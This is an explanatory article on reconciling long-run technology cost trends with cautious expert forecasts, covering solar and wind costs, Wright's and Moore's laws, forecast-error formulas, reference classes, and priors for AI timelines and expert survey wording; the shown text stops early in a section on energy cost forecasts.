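# How to weigh a long-run trend against cautious expert forecasts

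## The disagreement and the terms needed to work on it

Between 2010 and 2020 the cost of solar power fell by about 15% a year. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) compares that fall with 2,905 projections from nine teams of energy modellers. The projected falls averaged 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%. Modellers call such figures "projections" to signal that they do not intend them as forecasts, but the figures still inform climate policy.

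A *trend forecast* extends a long record of progress into the future, and an *expert forecast* is what people who know the field expect. In many fields, the trend forecast is for faster progress. The experts can often give reasons for expecting less, such as that the easy savings are gone, a material is getting scarce, or permits take longer every year. Someone who has both forecasts has to decide what to believe, and supporters of each have grounds for telling him to ignore the other.

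Farmer and Lafond (2015) argue in *How predictable is technological progress?* that experts share the same information, follow one another and sometimes have a stake in the answer, and that outsiders find it hard to check how accurate they have been. Ryan Wiser of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory recalled in NREL's *A Decade of Transformation* that he and his colleagues had once expected large American solar projects to cost about $2,500 per kilowatt in 2050; in 2022 such projects cost $1,000. But experts are not always too cautious. Farmer and Lafond's own example of expert error is American nuclear power, where cost forecasts were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

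One argument against relying on trends is that most things do not have one. Way and colleagues found that the great majority of technologies have had roughly constant costs after inflation, so anyone who cites solar panels as proof that trends continue is picking a winner with hindsight. Trends also break, and a smooth total can hide parts that move differently. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) found that wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, while the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not declined at all. As turbines become a smaller share of the total cost, the total falls more slowly. They therefore expect the cost of wind electricity to level off at around $35 per megawatt-hour. They expect no such floor for solar, because the costs of panels and of the rest of the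 installation have both fallen by roughly 12% a year.

Farmer also co-wrote the 2022 paper by Way and colleagues, which reports that modellers had repeatedly put floors in their solar cost forecasts, that actual costs had repeatedly fallen below them, and that no empirical evidence supported such floors. The two papers are more compatible than they seem, because the solar floors were assumed, while the wind floor extrapolates a flat line from almost three decades of measured costs. An objection to a trend deserves about as much weight as the evidence behind it, and an expert's median alone does not show what that evidence is. Farmer and Lafond's advice to use trends and expert opinion side by side is sensible, but it leaves open how to do so.

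### Probabilities, and how to check them

A *probability distribution* spreads 100% of belief over the possible outcomes. For a train due at 9:00, a regular passenger might put 60% on it arriving by 9:02, 30% on it arriving between 9:02 and 9:10, and 10% on it arriving later. The outcome is equally likely to fall above or below the *median*, which here is a little before 9:02. A passenger with a connection at 9:10 cares about the last 10%, which she can't work out from the median. Expert surveys often add a *90% range*, which usually leaves out 5% of the probability at each end.

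Farmer and Lafond give a forecast of this kind for solar modules. Using data up to 2013, they estimated a roughly 5% chance that a module would be no cheaper in 2030. That probability is more useful to a planner than a single predicted price for 2030, which would almost certainly have been wrong.

Stated probabilities are useful only if they are *calibrated*, meaning that they match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain. People can then take her numbers at face value, but calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. She would also be calibrated if she said 30% every day in a town where it rains on 30% of days.

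Checking it takes many forecasts, and trend methods have an advantage here because a computer can make thousands of *hindcasts*, which are forecasts made as if from a past date, using only the data available then, and scored against what followed. Way and colleagues describe a test of roughly 6,000 hindcasts on 50 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, in which the errors were about as large as the method had predicted. Experts rarely leave a record that long. Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, found that experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models for energy costs in 2030. A narrow range can reflect either real knowledge or overconfidence, and the range alone doesn't show which.

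### The outside view and the inside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, he recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'*, he asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum specialist, Seymour Fox, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average, and the book took eight more years.

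The other teams are a *reference class*, the set of past cases that someone compares the present case with. The share of them that gave up, 40%, is a *base rate*, the frequency of an outcome in that class. The team made its first guesses from the *inside view*, by thinking about its own plan, chapters and pace. Taking the *outside view* means setting those details aside and starting from how similar cases turned out. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) blame the inside view for over-optimistic forecasts, because it bases predictions on plans and scenarios.

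Kahneman claims little for the story as evidence. He calls the accuracy of the outside forecast a fluke in this instance, and the statistics came from one man's memory. He argues more generally that a forecast based on a well-chosen reference class will be roughly right, while one based on the inside view may be far off.

The most important detail for interpreting an expert forecast is that Fox's own written guess was as optimistic as everyone else's. He knew the relevant history but did not use it until somebody asked. An expert's forecast can leave out relevant things the expert knows, and asking a different question sometimes brings them out. In the extract reproduced in *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, nobody in the room disputed that the figures were relevant, but the group dropped the subject and carried on, even though several of them were professionals in the logic of forecasting.

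A forecast can depend on which reference class the forecaster chooses. Suppose a product has become cheaper for twenty years. Compared with all technologies, a further large fall in its price looks unlikely, since most costs stay flat. Compared with technologies that have already been improving for decades, it looks likely, because, according to Way and colleagues, rates of improvement in that group are remarkably consistent. Both statements can be true. The second class is more similar to the product but smaller, and whoever assembles it has to take care to include products whose progress stalled.

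The original usage of "outside view" and "inside view" does not support applying the first to the trend forecast and the second to the expert forecast. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a message to a mailing list, quotes a review by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that classes "extrapolating trends" as an inside view, along with constructing scenarios, because the forecaster is still looking only at the case in hand. Hanson, an economist, then asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine one innovation in detail and forget how long similar ones took. He used the outside view to argue for expecting slower progress, whereas for solar power, past statistics supported expecting faster progress.

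People have since come to use "outside view" more loosely. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* lists its current meanings, including reference classes, trend extrapolation, deference to expert surveys and gut feeling about what sounds weird. Under this looser usage, both sides of the dispute can claim the outside view. The essay recommends dropping the term and naming the method, which is good advice for this problem. Hindcasting brings a trend forecast closer to the original idea by measuring how often other products' trends, extended in the same way, turned out right.

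### Priors and odds

A *prior* is what a forecaster believes before seeing new evidence. In Kahneman's example, a forecaster guessing a woman's height knows only that she lives in New York City, so the best guess is the average for women there. The forecaster then learns that her son is the starting centre of his high school basketball team, and raises the guess. A prior often comes from a base rate, but it can also come from a theory or a hunch, and it helps to say which.

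A prior is *strong* when it takes a lot of evidence to shift it. If a coin from somebody's pocket lands heads eight times in ten, almost everyone still puts the chance of heads on the next toss at about 50%. Most people have no firm opinion about how drawing pins land, so if one lands point up eight times in ten, they will move a long way towards 80%. People who disagree about a trend often both have strong priors. One year of contrary data will do little to change the mind of someone impressed by twenty years of falling costs, or of an engineer who thinks the easy savings are gone.

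*Odds* express a probability as the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A 20% chance of rain is odds of 1 to 4. Odds are convenient because evidence multiplies them. If a certain kind of red sky comes three times as often before wet days as before dry ones, seeing it turns odds of 1 to 4 into 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. Odds also show how far apart two confident people can be, even when their probabilities look close. Chances of 90% and 99% are odds of 9 to 1 and 99 to 1, so moving from the first to the second takes evidence that multiplies the odds by 11.

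### Logarithms and an invented product

When a price falls from 100 to 50 and then from 50 to 25, each fall lets the buyer get twice as much for the same money, although the second fall is only half as large. Each also lowers the natural logarithm of the price by the same amount, 0.69, so logarithms suit technologies that improve by a fairly steady percentage. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* follows solar modules from $106 to $0.38 per watt. On an ordinary chart, that fall would look like a steep drop followed by a nearly flat line, whereas a steady percentage fall is a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

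Logarithms also have two practical advantages. Yearly changes add up, so ten years at −0.10 a year make −1.0, and a forecast price can never be negative. A price of 100 that falls by 9.5 every year is negative by the eleventh year, but one that falls by 9.5% every year stays above zero. A small logarithmic change is close to the percentage change (−0.10 is a fall of 9.5%), but a large one is not (−1.0 is a fall of 63%).

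Suppose an invented product costs 100 today, after inflation, and has a record of 20 yearly changes. Its log cost fell by an average of 0.10 a year, which is its *drift*, so it cost about 739 when the record began. The yearly changes had a standard deviation of 0.15, which is its *volatility*. If the changes followed a bell curve, the yearly change in cost was between a 22% fall and a 5% rise in about two years out of three, and the cost rose in about one year out of four.

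Experts on the product have seen the same record. Their median forecast for its cost in ten years is 70, and their 90% range runs from 49 to 100, where 100 would mean no progress. In money, the range extends further above the median than below it, but it is symmetric on a log scale because 49/70 and 70/100 both equal 0.7.

The question is whether the cost will be below 50 in ten years.

| | Cost in ten years | Change in log cost | Average fall per year |
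|---|---|---|---|
| Trend carried forward | 37 | −1.00 | 9.5% |
| Threshold in the question | 50 | −0.69 | 6.7% |
| Experts' median | 70 | −0.36 | 3.5% |

Everyone here expects the product to get cheaper, but they disagree about how fast. The threshold lies almost exactly midway between the two central forecasts on a logarithmic scale, so those forecasts alone cannot resolve the disagreement. Much depends on how widely each side should spread its probability and how much trust each side has earned.

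A good resolution gives the forecaster one probability that the cost will be below 50, which he can act on and others can later score, even if the two camps still disagree. It also lists, in advance, the observations that would change that probability and roughly how far each would move it, because two people who both say 40% may react quite differently to next year's price. Finally, it includes a decision on whether to wait for those observations. A firm that is thinking of building a factory around the cheaper product may learn a good deal from two more years of prices, but waiting would delay the factory by two years.

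## Turning a past trend into a probability

Extending the invented product's trend for ten years gives a cost of 37, but that single figure does not give the probability that the cost will be below 50. To estimate that probability, a forecaster has to choose a curve to extend and then check how far off past forecasts from similar curves have been. Most of the evidence from such tests concerns two curves, Moore's law and Wright's law.

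### Progress with time and progress with production

Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use *Moore's law* for any cost that falls by a steady percentage each year. *Wright's law* is older. Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 that the cost of aeroplanes falls by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubles, where cumulative production counts every unit ever made. That percentage is the *learning rate*. With C for cost, t for time and X for cumulative production:

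- Moore's law: C = C₀ · e^(μt), where μ is the drift, which is negative when the cost is falling
- Wright's law: C = B · X^(−w), so that each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^(−w)

Under Moore's law, the cost falls over time regardless of what anyone does, whereas under Wright's law a government can bring it down sooner by paying for more production. A forecaster using Wright's law also has to predict production before predicting the cost.

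Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such laws on 62 technologies with records of 10 to 39 years. Four were Moore's law, Wright's law, Wright's law with a one-year lag, and Goddard's law, which links cost to annual production and so to economies of scale. The other two were Nordhaus's model, which combines time with cumulative production, and the model of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, which combines annual with cumulative production. The researchers used each law to forecast costs from every possible past date and measured the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs.

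Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law did worse over short horizons, while the Sinclair model and, to a lesser extent, Moore's law did worse over long ones. Nordhaus's model fitted the past well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the ranking. They took this as a sign of *overfitting*, which happens when a flexible model fits the random variation in past data as well as the pattern. Among the other laws, the choice mattered little, because forecast errors varied about ten times as much from one technology to another as from one law to another.

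The two leading laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially too. Suppose the cumulative production of the hypothetical product has grown by 0.30 a year in logarithms, or about 35%. Its log cost has fallen by 0.10 a year, so w is 0.10/0.30, or one third, and each doubling of production has cut the cost by about 21%. Because production grew at a steady rate, nobody could have told the two laws apart using the past twenty years of data. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed out this equivalence decades before Nagy and colleagues found that it held closely across their data.

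Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts once production growth slows. If the growth of the invented product's cumulative production halves to 0.15 a year, the expected fall in log cost under Wright's law drops to 0.05 a year, and the median cost in ten years is 61 instead of 37. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at current growth rates solar and wind power would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their growth must slow before then. Under plausible scenarios for that slowdown, Wright's law gives a median solar cost of $12 to $15 per megawatt-hour in 2050, against about $8 under Moore's law. They consider the choice between the laws an open question. They cite a study of the Second World War in which higher demand brought prices down, but a plain exponential trend predicted about as well as Wright's law.

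### From a trend line to a spread of outcomes

Nagy and colleagues fitted a line through each whole record, and their forecasts start from the line, wherever the latest price happens to be. Solar prices had risen above the line in the last years of their data, so their forecast for the very next year was a sharp drop. Farmer and Lafond start from the latest price instead. In their model, a *random walk with drift*, each year's log cost y is last year's plus the drift plus a random shock n:

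y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

A shock in this model is permanent. If the cost one year is 20% higher than forecast, the forecast for every later year shifts up. Farmer and Lafond found that this model forecasts better on average than the fitted line, especially over short horizons.

The model also makes it possible to work out how wrong the forecast is likely to be. Call the horizon τ years, the number of past yearly changes m, and the volatility K. The forecaster takes the latest log cost and adds τ times the estimated drift. The error is then:

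error = τ × (true drift − estimated drift) + the sum of τ future shocks

Each future shock has a standard deviation of K, so its variance is K². The variances of independent shocks add, so their sum over τ years has a variance of K²τ. This uncertainty would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly.

The forecaster doesn't know it, however, and estimates it by averaging m past changes. An average of m independent changes has a variance of K²/m. Multiplying the drift by τ multiplies its variance by τ², so the drift error contributes K²τ²/m. It grows faster than the accumulated shocks because good and bad years partly cancel, whereas a wrong drift pushes the forecast in the same direction every year. Adding the two contributions gives:

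variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

Random future changes and error in the estimated drift contribute equally to a forecast's uncertainty when the horizon is as long as the record. In a thirty-year forecast based on twenty years of data, most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the drift.

For the invented product, K is 0.15, τ is 10 and m is 20. (The drift and volatility match the ones Farmer and Lafond estimated for solar modules, which had a longer record.) The calculation goes as follows:

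1. The median log change is 10 × (−0.10) = −1.0, so the median cost is 100 × e^(−1.0), or about 37.
2. The variance is 0.15² × (10 + 100/20) = 0.0225 × 15, or about 0.34. Its square root, the standard deviation of log cost, is about 0.58.
3. A cost of 50 is a log change of −0.69, which is 0.31 above the median, or about 0.53 standard deviations.
4. In a bell curve, about 70% of the probability lies below that point.

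The trend therefore gives about a 70% chance that the cost will be below 50. Strictly, because the volatility is also estimated, the calculation requires a slightly wider curve than the bell curve, but with twenty yearly changes the answer is still 70%. If the true drift were known to be −0.10, the probability would be 74%. If the forecaster had only the last five changes, with the same average and volatility, it would be about 64%.

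### How the formula fared against real forecasts

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts on 53 technologies. They used only the five most recent yearly changes for each forecast, because many records are short and a small window allows more tests. That gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The forecasts overlap heavily, so Farmer and Lafond generated thousands of artificial data sets with the same structure to find out how much scatter to expect by chance.

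The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond traced the gap to *autocorrelation*, a tendency for surprises to continue. A cost that falls unexpectedly fast one year tends to do so again the next, so shocks cancel less than the formula assumes. Some of the autocorrelation may come from the data, because many of the yearly figures are averages over the year, and averaging a random walk makes neighbouring changes correlated.

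Farmer and Lafond added a parameter θ, the share of one year's surprise that carries over into the next year's change. Averaging the estimates for individual technologies gave 0.25, while choosing the value that made the predicted errors match the actual ones gave 0.63. Statistical tests rejected 0.25 and accepted 0.63, but they had chosen 0.63 to fit those same errors. They also doubt that one value is right for every technology, and 0.63 probably also compensates for things the model leaves out, such as occasional changes of trend. A forecaster can use it as a correction that has worked on average without believing that 63% of every surprise carries over.

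With autocorrelation, the variance becomes K²A/(1 + θ²), where A = −2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m). For the invented product this gives:

| Assumption about shocks | Standard deviation of log cost | 90% range for cost | Chance below 50 | Chance of no fall at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (θ = 0) | 0.58 | 14 to 96 | 70% | 4% |
| θ = 0.25 | 0.69 | 12 to 115 | 67% | 7% |
| θ = 0.63 | 0.78 | 10 to 132 | 65% | 10% |

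The chance of a cost below 50 falls from 70% towards 50% as the curve widens, but it cannot drop below 50% because the median stays at 37. The same is true of any threshold worse than the median. A sceptic who says only that the future is very uncertain can therefore argue the trend's 70% down to 60% or 55%, but to get it below 50% he has to give a reason to expect slower progress than in the past. Widening the curve affects the tail more than the middle, and it more than doubles the chance that the product will be no cheaper in ten years. A firm that would go bankrupt in that case should care more about that probability than about the chance of a cost below 50.

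### Window, curve and trend breaks

All of these figures rest on a drift of −0.10, and several reasonable choices could change it. One is the *window*, the years of data the forecaster uses. Suppose the product's log cost had fallen by 0.14 a year in the first ten years of its record and by 0.06 a year in the last ten. The average fall over the whole record would still be 0.10 a year. Someone who used only the last ten years would get a median cost of 55 and, even with the simple formula with independent shocks, only about a 45% chance of a cost below 50.

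The apparent slowdown could be chance. With a volatility of 0.15, two ten-year averages from an unchanged process would differ by at least that much about one time in four, and autocorrelation makes such gaps more common. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, errors shrank as the window grew from 4 yearly changes to 16, roughly as they should if drifts are stable. They recommend the longest window available, though fewer than a third of their technologies had records long enough to test more than 16 changes. A forecaster who prefers a recent window should have a reason besides the slowdown itself, such as a change in how manufacturers make the product.

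The form of the curve can matter more. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a review of 25 studies that extrapolate technology trends, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) observe that success depends on choosing a suitable curve. If Wright's law holds for the invented product and production growth halves, as in the earlier example, the chance of a cost below 50 is about 40%, even with the wider spread from θ = 0.63. Production is also hard to predict. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) forecast solar output with S-curves, which rise exponentially and then level off. Their 90% range for 2050 runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a factor of 16, or four doublings. If the invented product's cumulative production were that uncertain, a learning rate of 21% would make its cost two and a half times as high at the bottom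 of the production range as at the top, before allowing for error in the learning rate.

Forecasters who accept Wright's law and know the learning rate still have to decide whose production counts. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) examines electrolysers, which split water to make hydrogen. The two main designs are the older alkaline type and PEM, a newer type with a membrane. At a learning rate of 20%, halving a cost takes a little over three doublings of production. If production of either design lowers PEM costs, the doublings start from about 24 gigawatts of installed capacity, nearly all of it alkaline. Halving the cost of the PEM stack, the core of the machine, from $600 to $300 per kilowatt then takes about $60 billion of spending on stacks. If only PEM production counts, the doublings start from about 1 gigawatt, and the same halving takes about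 $3 billion. Reaching $100 per kilowatt takes more than $890 billion in the first case and about $41 billion in the second.

Atouife and Jenkins regard both assumptions as defensible. The designs share little in materials or supply chains, which favours separate curves, but some know-how probably passes between them. Atouife and Jenkins recommend running several structures and checking whether the decision stays the same. To estimate the probability of reaching a stated cost by a stated date, a forecaster can also give each structure a weight. The spread will then usually be wider than under any one structure, which is appropriate when the structure itself is in dispute. The same choice of curve arises in models of world economic growth and in extrapolations of the length of task that AI systems can complete.

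A *trend break* is a lasting change in the drift. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge several clear breaks in their data, which they didn't model. These breaks contributed to the hindcast errors, so a forecaster who uses θ = 0.63 has already allowed for about as many breaks as the 53 technologies had. That allowance doesn't cover a specific reason to expect a break. Suppose an engineer persuades the forecaster that there is a 20% chance the cost will stop falling now, because a key material has reached its price floor. With no drift, the cost would still have about a 14% chance of being below 50 in ten years, through lucky shocks. The combined probability is 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 14%, or about 55%. This is a larger change than the autocorrelation made, and it depends entirely on the engineer's argument, so the 20% needs as much scrutiny as anything in the trend model.

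### Which technologies get counted

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. The 13 include nuclear electricity, whose log cost rose by an average of 0.13 a year, as well as crude oil, petrol, maize and cane sugar. Leaving them out makes sense in a paper about technologies that improve, but it makes trends look more dependable than they are.

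They applied the test to each complete record, including the years that the hindcasts were supposed to predict, so it mainly removed the forecasting failures that an expert would warn about. Suppose a product's cost fell for ten years and then climbed back for ten. A hindcast from year ten would have been far too optimistic, but the product is excluded because its cost shows no significant fall over the full twenty years. A product whose cost was flat for ten years and then fell fast stays in the sample, and its trend forecast from year ten would have been too cautious.

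The size of the effect is unclear. The invented product passes the test easily, with a drift about three standard errors from zero, so its chance of stalling cannot be taken as 13 in 66. A forecaster needs to know what share of products stalled after twenty equally convincing years, and Farmer and Lafond do not report this. They do report that, for horizons beyond 11 years, actual progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, even in the sample that favours trends. They also got similar results when they repeated the analysis on random halves of the sample, which shows that the findings do not depend on a few technologies, but this check cannot reveal a bias that all 53 technologies share.

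The records had also been selected earlier, because they entered the database based on availability, and people are more likely to keep a long price record for a product that succeeded. Roughly three quarters of the 53 are chemicals and basic materials such as polystyrene, ammonia and aluminium, and the main source for the chemicals was a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book. The hindcasts are therefore better evidence about a new plastic than about a new kind of software.

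This kind of selection mostly makes the estimated drift less reliable. It affects the formula for the spread less, because a product with a true drift of zero still fits a random walk. A forecaster who suspects such selection should shift the median towards slower progress, probably by a modest amount if the product has a long and steady record.

### Sudden jumps

Progress can also jump ahead of its trend. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for such jumps in 38 historical trends in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a quantity had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, the jump was 95 years, because 100 years of progress had come in 5. It classed jumps of at least 100 years as large, and those that clearly departed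 from a well-formed trend as robust.

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large and robust jump. Nuclear weapons produced a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per unit weight of explosive. The first transatlantic telegraph cable produced one equal to 2,085 years of progress in message speed across the ocean. Particle accelerators, computer chess between 1984 and 2018, and the capacity of telecommunications cables had no jump of even ten years.

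To use this as a base rate, a forecaster has to choose whether to count jumps per year or per data point. Across a set of trends that includes few costs, AI Impacts found an average of 0.001 large robust jumps per trend per year, or about a 1% chance of a jump over ten years. It also found that 1.4% of new data points were such jumps, which would give about a 13% chance of at least one over ten yearly prices. The rates differ so much because some series run for centuries with few data points. The yearly rate suits a ten-year question better, although the slow early centuries may make it too low for a modern industry. However, both rates are biased upward because AI Impacts deliberately picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, and it presents the results as a loose upper bound.

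Jumps hardly matter for the invented product. A jump would put the cost below 50, but that outcome already has a 65% chance, so a 1% chance of a jump adds less than half a percentage point. Even a 13% chance would add only about 5 points. Jumps matter more for outcomes that the trend makes very unlikely, such as a cost below 5.

Whether a change counts as a jump also depends on the curve fitted to the past trend. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships jumped at least ten years ahead of the trend eleven times between 1637 and 1876, if the trend is assumed to be linear or exponential. A hyperbolic curve, whose percentage growth rate keeps rising, gives no jumps that large.

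### Events that have never happened

Sometimes forecasters have only a run of years in which an event did not happen, with no price record or other curve to extend. The oldest method for such cases is *Laplace's rule of succession*. It treats each year as a trial in which the event has the same unknown probability p of happening, and initially assumes that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

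The rule takes only a few steps to derive. If p were known, the chance of n failures in a row would be (1 − p)^n. Averaged over all values of p, that is 1/(n + 1). By the same reasoning, the chance of n + 1 failures in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that the next trial fails after n failures, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance that it succeeds is therefore:

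chance of success on the next trial = 1/(n + 2)

Over the next k trials, the chance of at least one success is k/(n + k + 1).

The result depends heavily on when the count begins, which the rule doesn't specify. Forecasters have applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly an AI system that can do any intellectual task a person can. Someone doing this in 2021 could have started from 1956, when a workshop founded the field of AI, and counted 65 failed years. That gives a 13% chance of AGI within ten years. Starting from 1843, when Ada Lovelace published her notes on Charles Babbage's calculating engine, gives 5%. Starting from 2000, on the grounds that earlier computers were too weak, gives 31%.

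The formula's starting assumption is also strange. Before the first trial, it gives a 1/2 chance of success, so in 1956 it would have given a 1/2 chance of AGI within a year. If each trial were a month instead of a year, it would have given the same chance of AGI within a month.

Tom Davidson identified severe problems with this use of the rule and proposed a repair in Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, which he wrote in 2021 for the grant-making organisation then called Open Philanthropy. He keeps the idea of repeated trials with an unknown chance of success, but the forecaster chooses four inputs:

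- the *first-trial probability*, f, which is the chance of success on the first attempt and reflects how hard the problem looked at the outset
- the number of *virtual successes*, v, which controls how fast failures lower the estimate (a higher number makes them count for less)
- the *regime start-time*, the date from which failures count
- the *trial definition*, for example one calendar year

After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(1/f + n/v). Laplace's rule is the case where f is 1/2 and v is 1. Davidson calls the result a *semi-informative prior* because it uses a little information about the problem but none about recent progress in the field.

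A lower first-trial probability makes the start date matter less. Here are the ten-year chances for someone forecasting in 2021, with one virtual success and an illustrative first-trial probability of 1 in 100:

| Count starts in | Failed years by 2021 | Laplace's rule | First-trial probability of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 178 | 5% | 3% |
| 1956 | 65 | 13% | 6% |
| 2000 | 21 | 31% | 8% |

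The highest figure under Laplace's rule is about six times the lowest, while in the last column it is only a little over twice the lowest. Most of the judgment now lies in choosing the 1 in 100. Davidson bases that input on common sense and reference classes, and he sometimes adjusts the inputs when the resulting probabilities look unreasonable. Such adjustment is a fair way to make beliefs consistent, but it lets a hunch about the answer influence the inputs, so the result is not independent evidence for the hunch.

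Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors*, a plain account of the framework, was also posted on the forum LessWrong as *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. A commenter there raised a harsher objection, arguing that a "first trial" at AGI is not clearly defined and can't be given a sensible probability, which makes the method useless. This is a strong objection to any precise figure. Research builds on earlier research, so the chance of success surely changes from year to year, whereas the method assumes it stays constant.

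The framework is still useful for showing how little a count of failures can support. If the count starts in 1956 with one virtual success, the ten-year chance can't exceed about 13%, however high the first-trial probability is. With two virtual successes, the limit is about 25%. Anyone who in 2021 gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years was starting the count much later, assuming that failures should hardly change the estimate, or relying on evidence about the field itself, such as measured progress in AI capabilities.

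## What expert caution has been worth

The experts on the invented product expect it to cost 70 in ten years, while its trend points to 37. How much weight to give their caution depends on what question they answered, why they are cautious, and how forecasts like theirs have turned out.

### The question behind the number

AI Impacts, the research project that counted jumps in technology trends, has also surveyed AI researchers about when machines will outdo people at work. It asked when there will be high-level machine intelligence, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asked about the full automation of labour, in a question that refers to occupations instead of tasks. The median date for full automation was 69 years later than the one for high-level machine intelligence, as Bouchard (2025) pointed out in a discussion of *A major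 flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*.

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably fill every occupation, and the full automation of occupations should come no later than that of tasks. Some people dispute that the two milestones are the same. Respondents may also picture a surgeon when they read "occupation" and a spreadsheet when they read "task". Someone who had seen only one of the two medians would have a very incomplete idea of what AI researchers expect.

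The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, had a different problem with the expert panel that Bouchard criticised. Its survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and the institute first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. Bouchard objected that even the slow scenario included AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots that could load a dishwasher. Panellists who expected much less had no lower option, and the label "slow" may have pulled their answers towards faster progress.

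Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied that the panellists had to pick the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. Some panellists even thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Bouchard correctly answered that nobody can tell from one version of a question how much its wording matters, and Murphy said the institute was testing other versions.

Bouchard also noticed that panellists had been asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, not how probable each scenario was. The institute could later score these answers. Suppose a panellist sees a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 80% of her colleagues to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The average share she expects is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10%, or 24%, but the most likely share is 10%. She could reasonably write down either figure, though her probability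 is 20%. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

The answer format can affect estimates even more than the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey by the same institute, which Bouchard also cites, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Murphy attributes this more to the difficulty of measuring very small probabilities than to wording effects in general. The invented question about a cost below 50 is less prone to both problems, because it specifies a price, a year and an inflation adjustment, and the disputed probability is not tiny.

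### Reasons for caution

An expert can know things that are not yet in the price record. Gambhir, Green and colleagues (2021), in *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?*, mention shortages of materials and physical limits on efficiency, either of which can stop a cost from falling as it did before. Regulation can have the same effect. If a government announces a stricter safety rule that takes effect in three years, people in the industry can estimate how much it will add to the cost, but a trend model has no data on it.

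Because reasons of this kind involve a specific mechanism, a forecaster can work out how much difference they make. Suppose an engineer says that one material accounts for 15 of the invented product's cost of 100 and can't get any cheaper. If the other costs keep falling by 0.10 a year in logarithms, they drop from 85 to 31 in ten years, and the product then costs 46. The bottleneck therefore raises the median only from 37 to 46. For a fixed cost to explain the experts' median of 70 by itself, it would have to make up about 53 of the 100. If nobody can point to fixed costs of that size, the experts must have other reasons.

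Some of those reasons have little to do with the product. One is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay too close to a number one already has in mind, such as today's price. Another is reputation. Ajay Gambhir told the news site Quartz that experts risk getting "laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in ten years, even though solar costs had fallen that fast. In the same interview he said that prices might hit floors, and the price of polysilicon had just pushed solar prices up slightly. Wrongly predicting a collapse in prices is riskier for a forecaster's reputation than wrongly predicting a modest fall, because fewer colleagues will have made the same mistake.

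Herding makes both problems harder to notice. Ten experts who have all read the same industry report may give similar forecasts, and their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself. Herding can also lead to optimism rather than caution, since people who have spent their careers on a technology may share a hope that it will succeed.

Experts rarely volunteer that they are anchored or afraid of looking foolish, and may not know it. A forecaster can ask them which costs will stop falling, when, and why, and can check how earlier forecasts by similar people turned out.

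### The record on energy costs

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of expert and trend forecasts for energy costs. They collected surveys in which experts had given probabilities for future costs. They then made forecasts from various past years with four trend methods, based on Wright's law or Moore's law, and compared both with actual costs in 2019. Only six technologies had the data for this.

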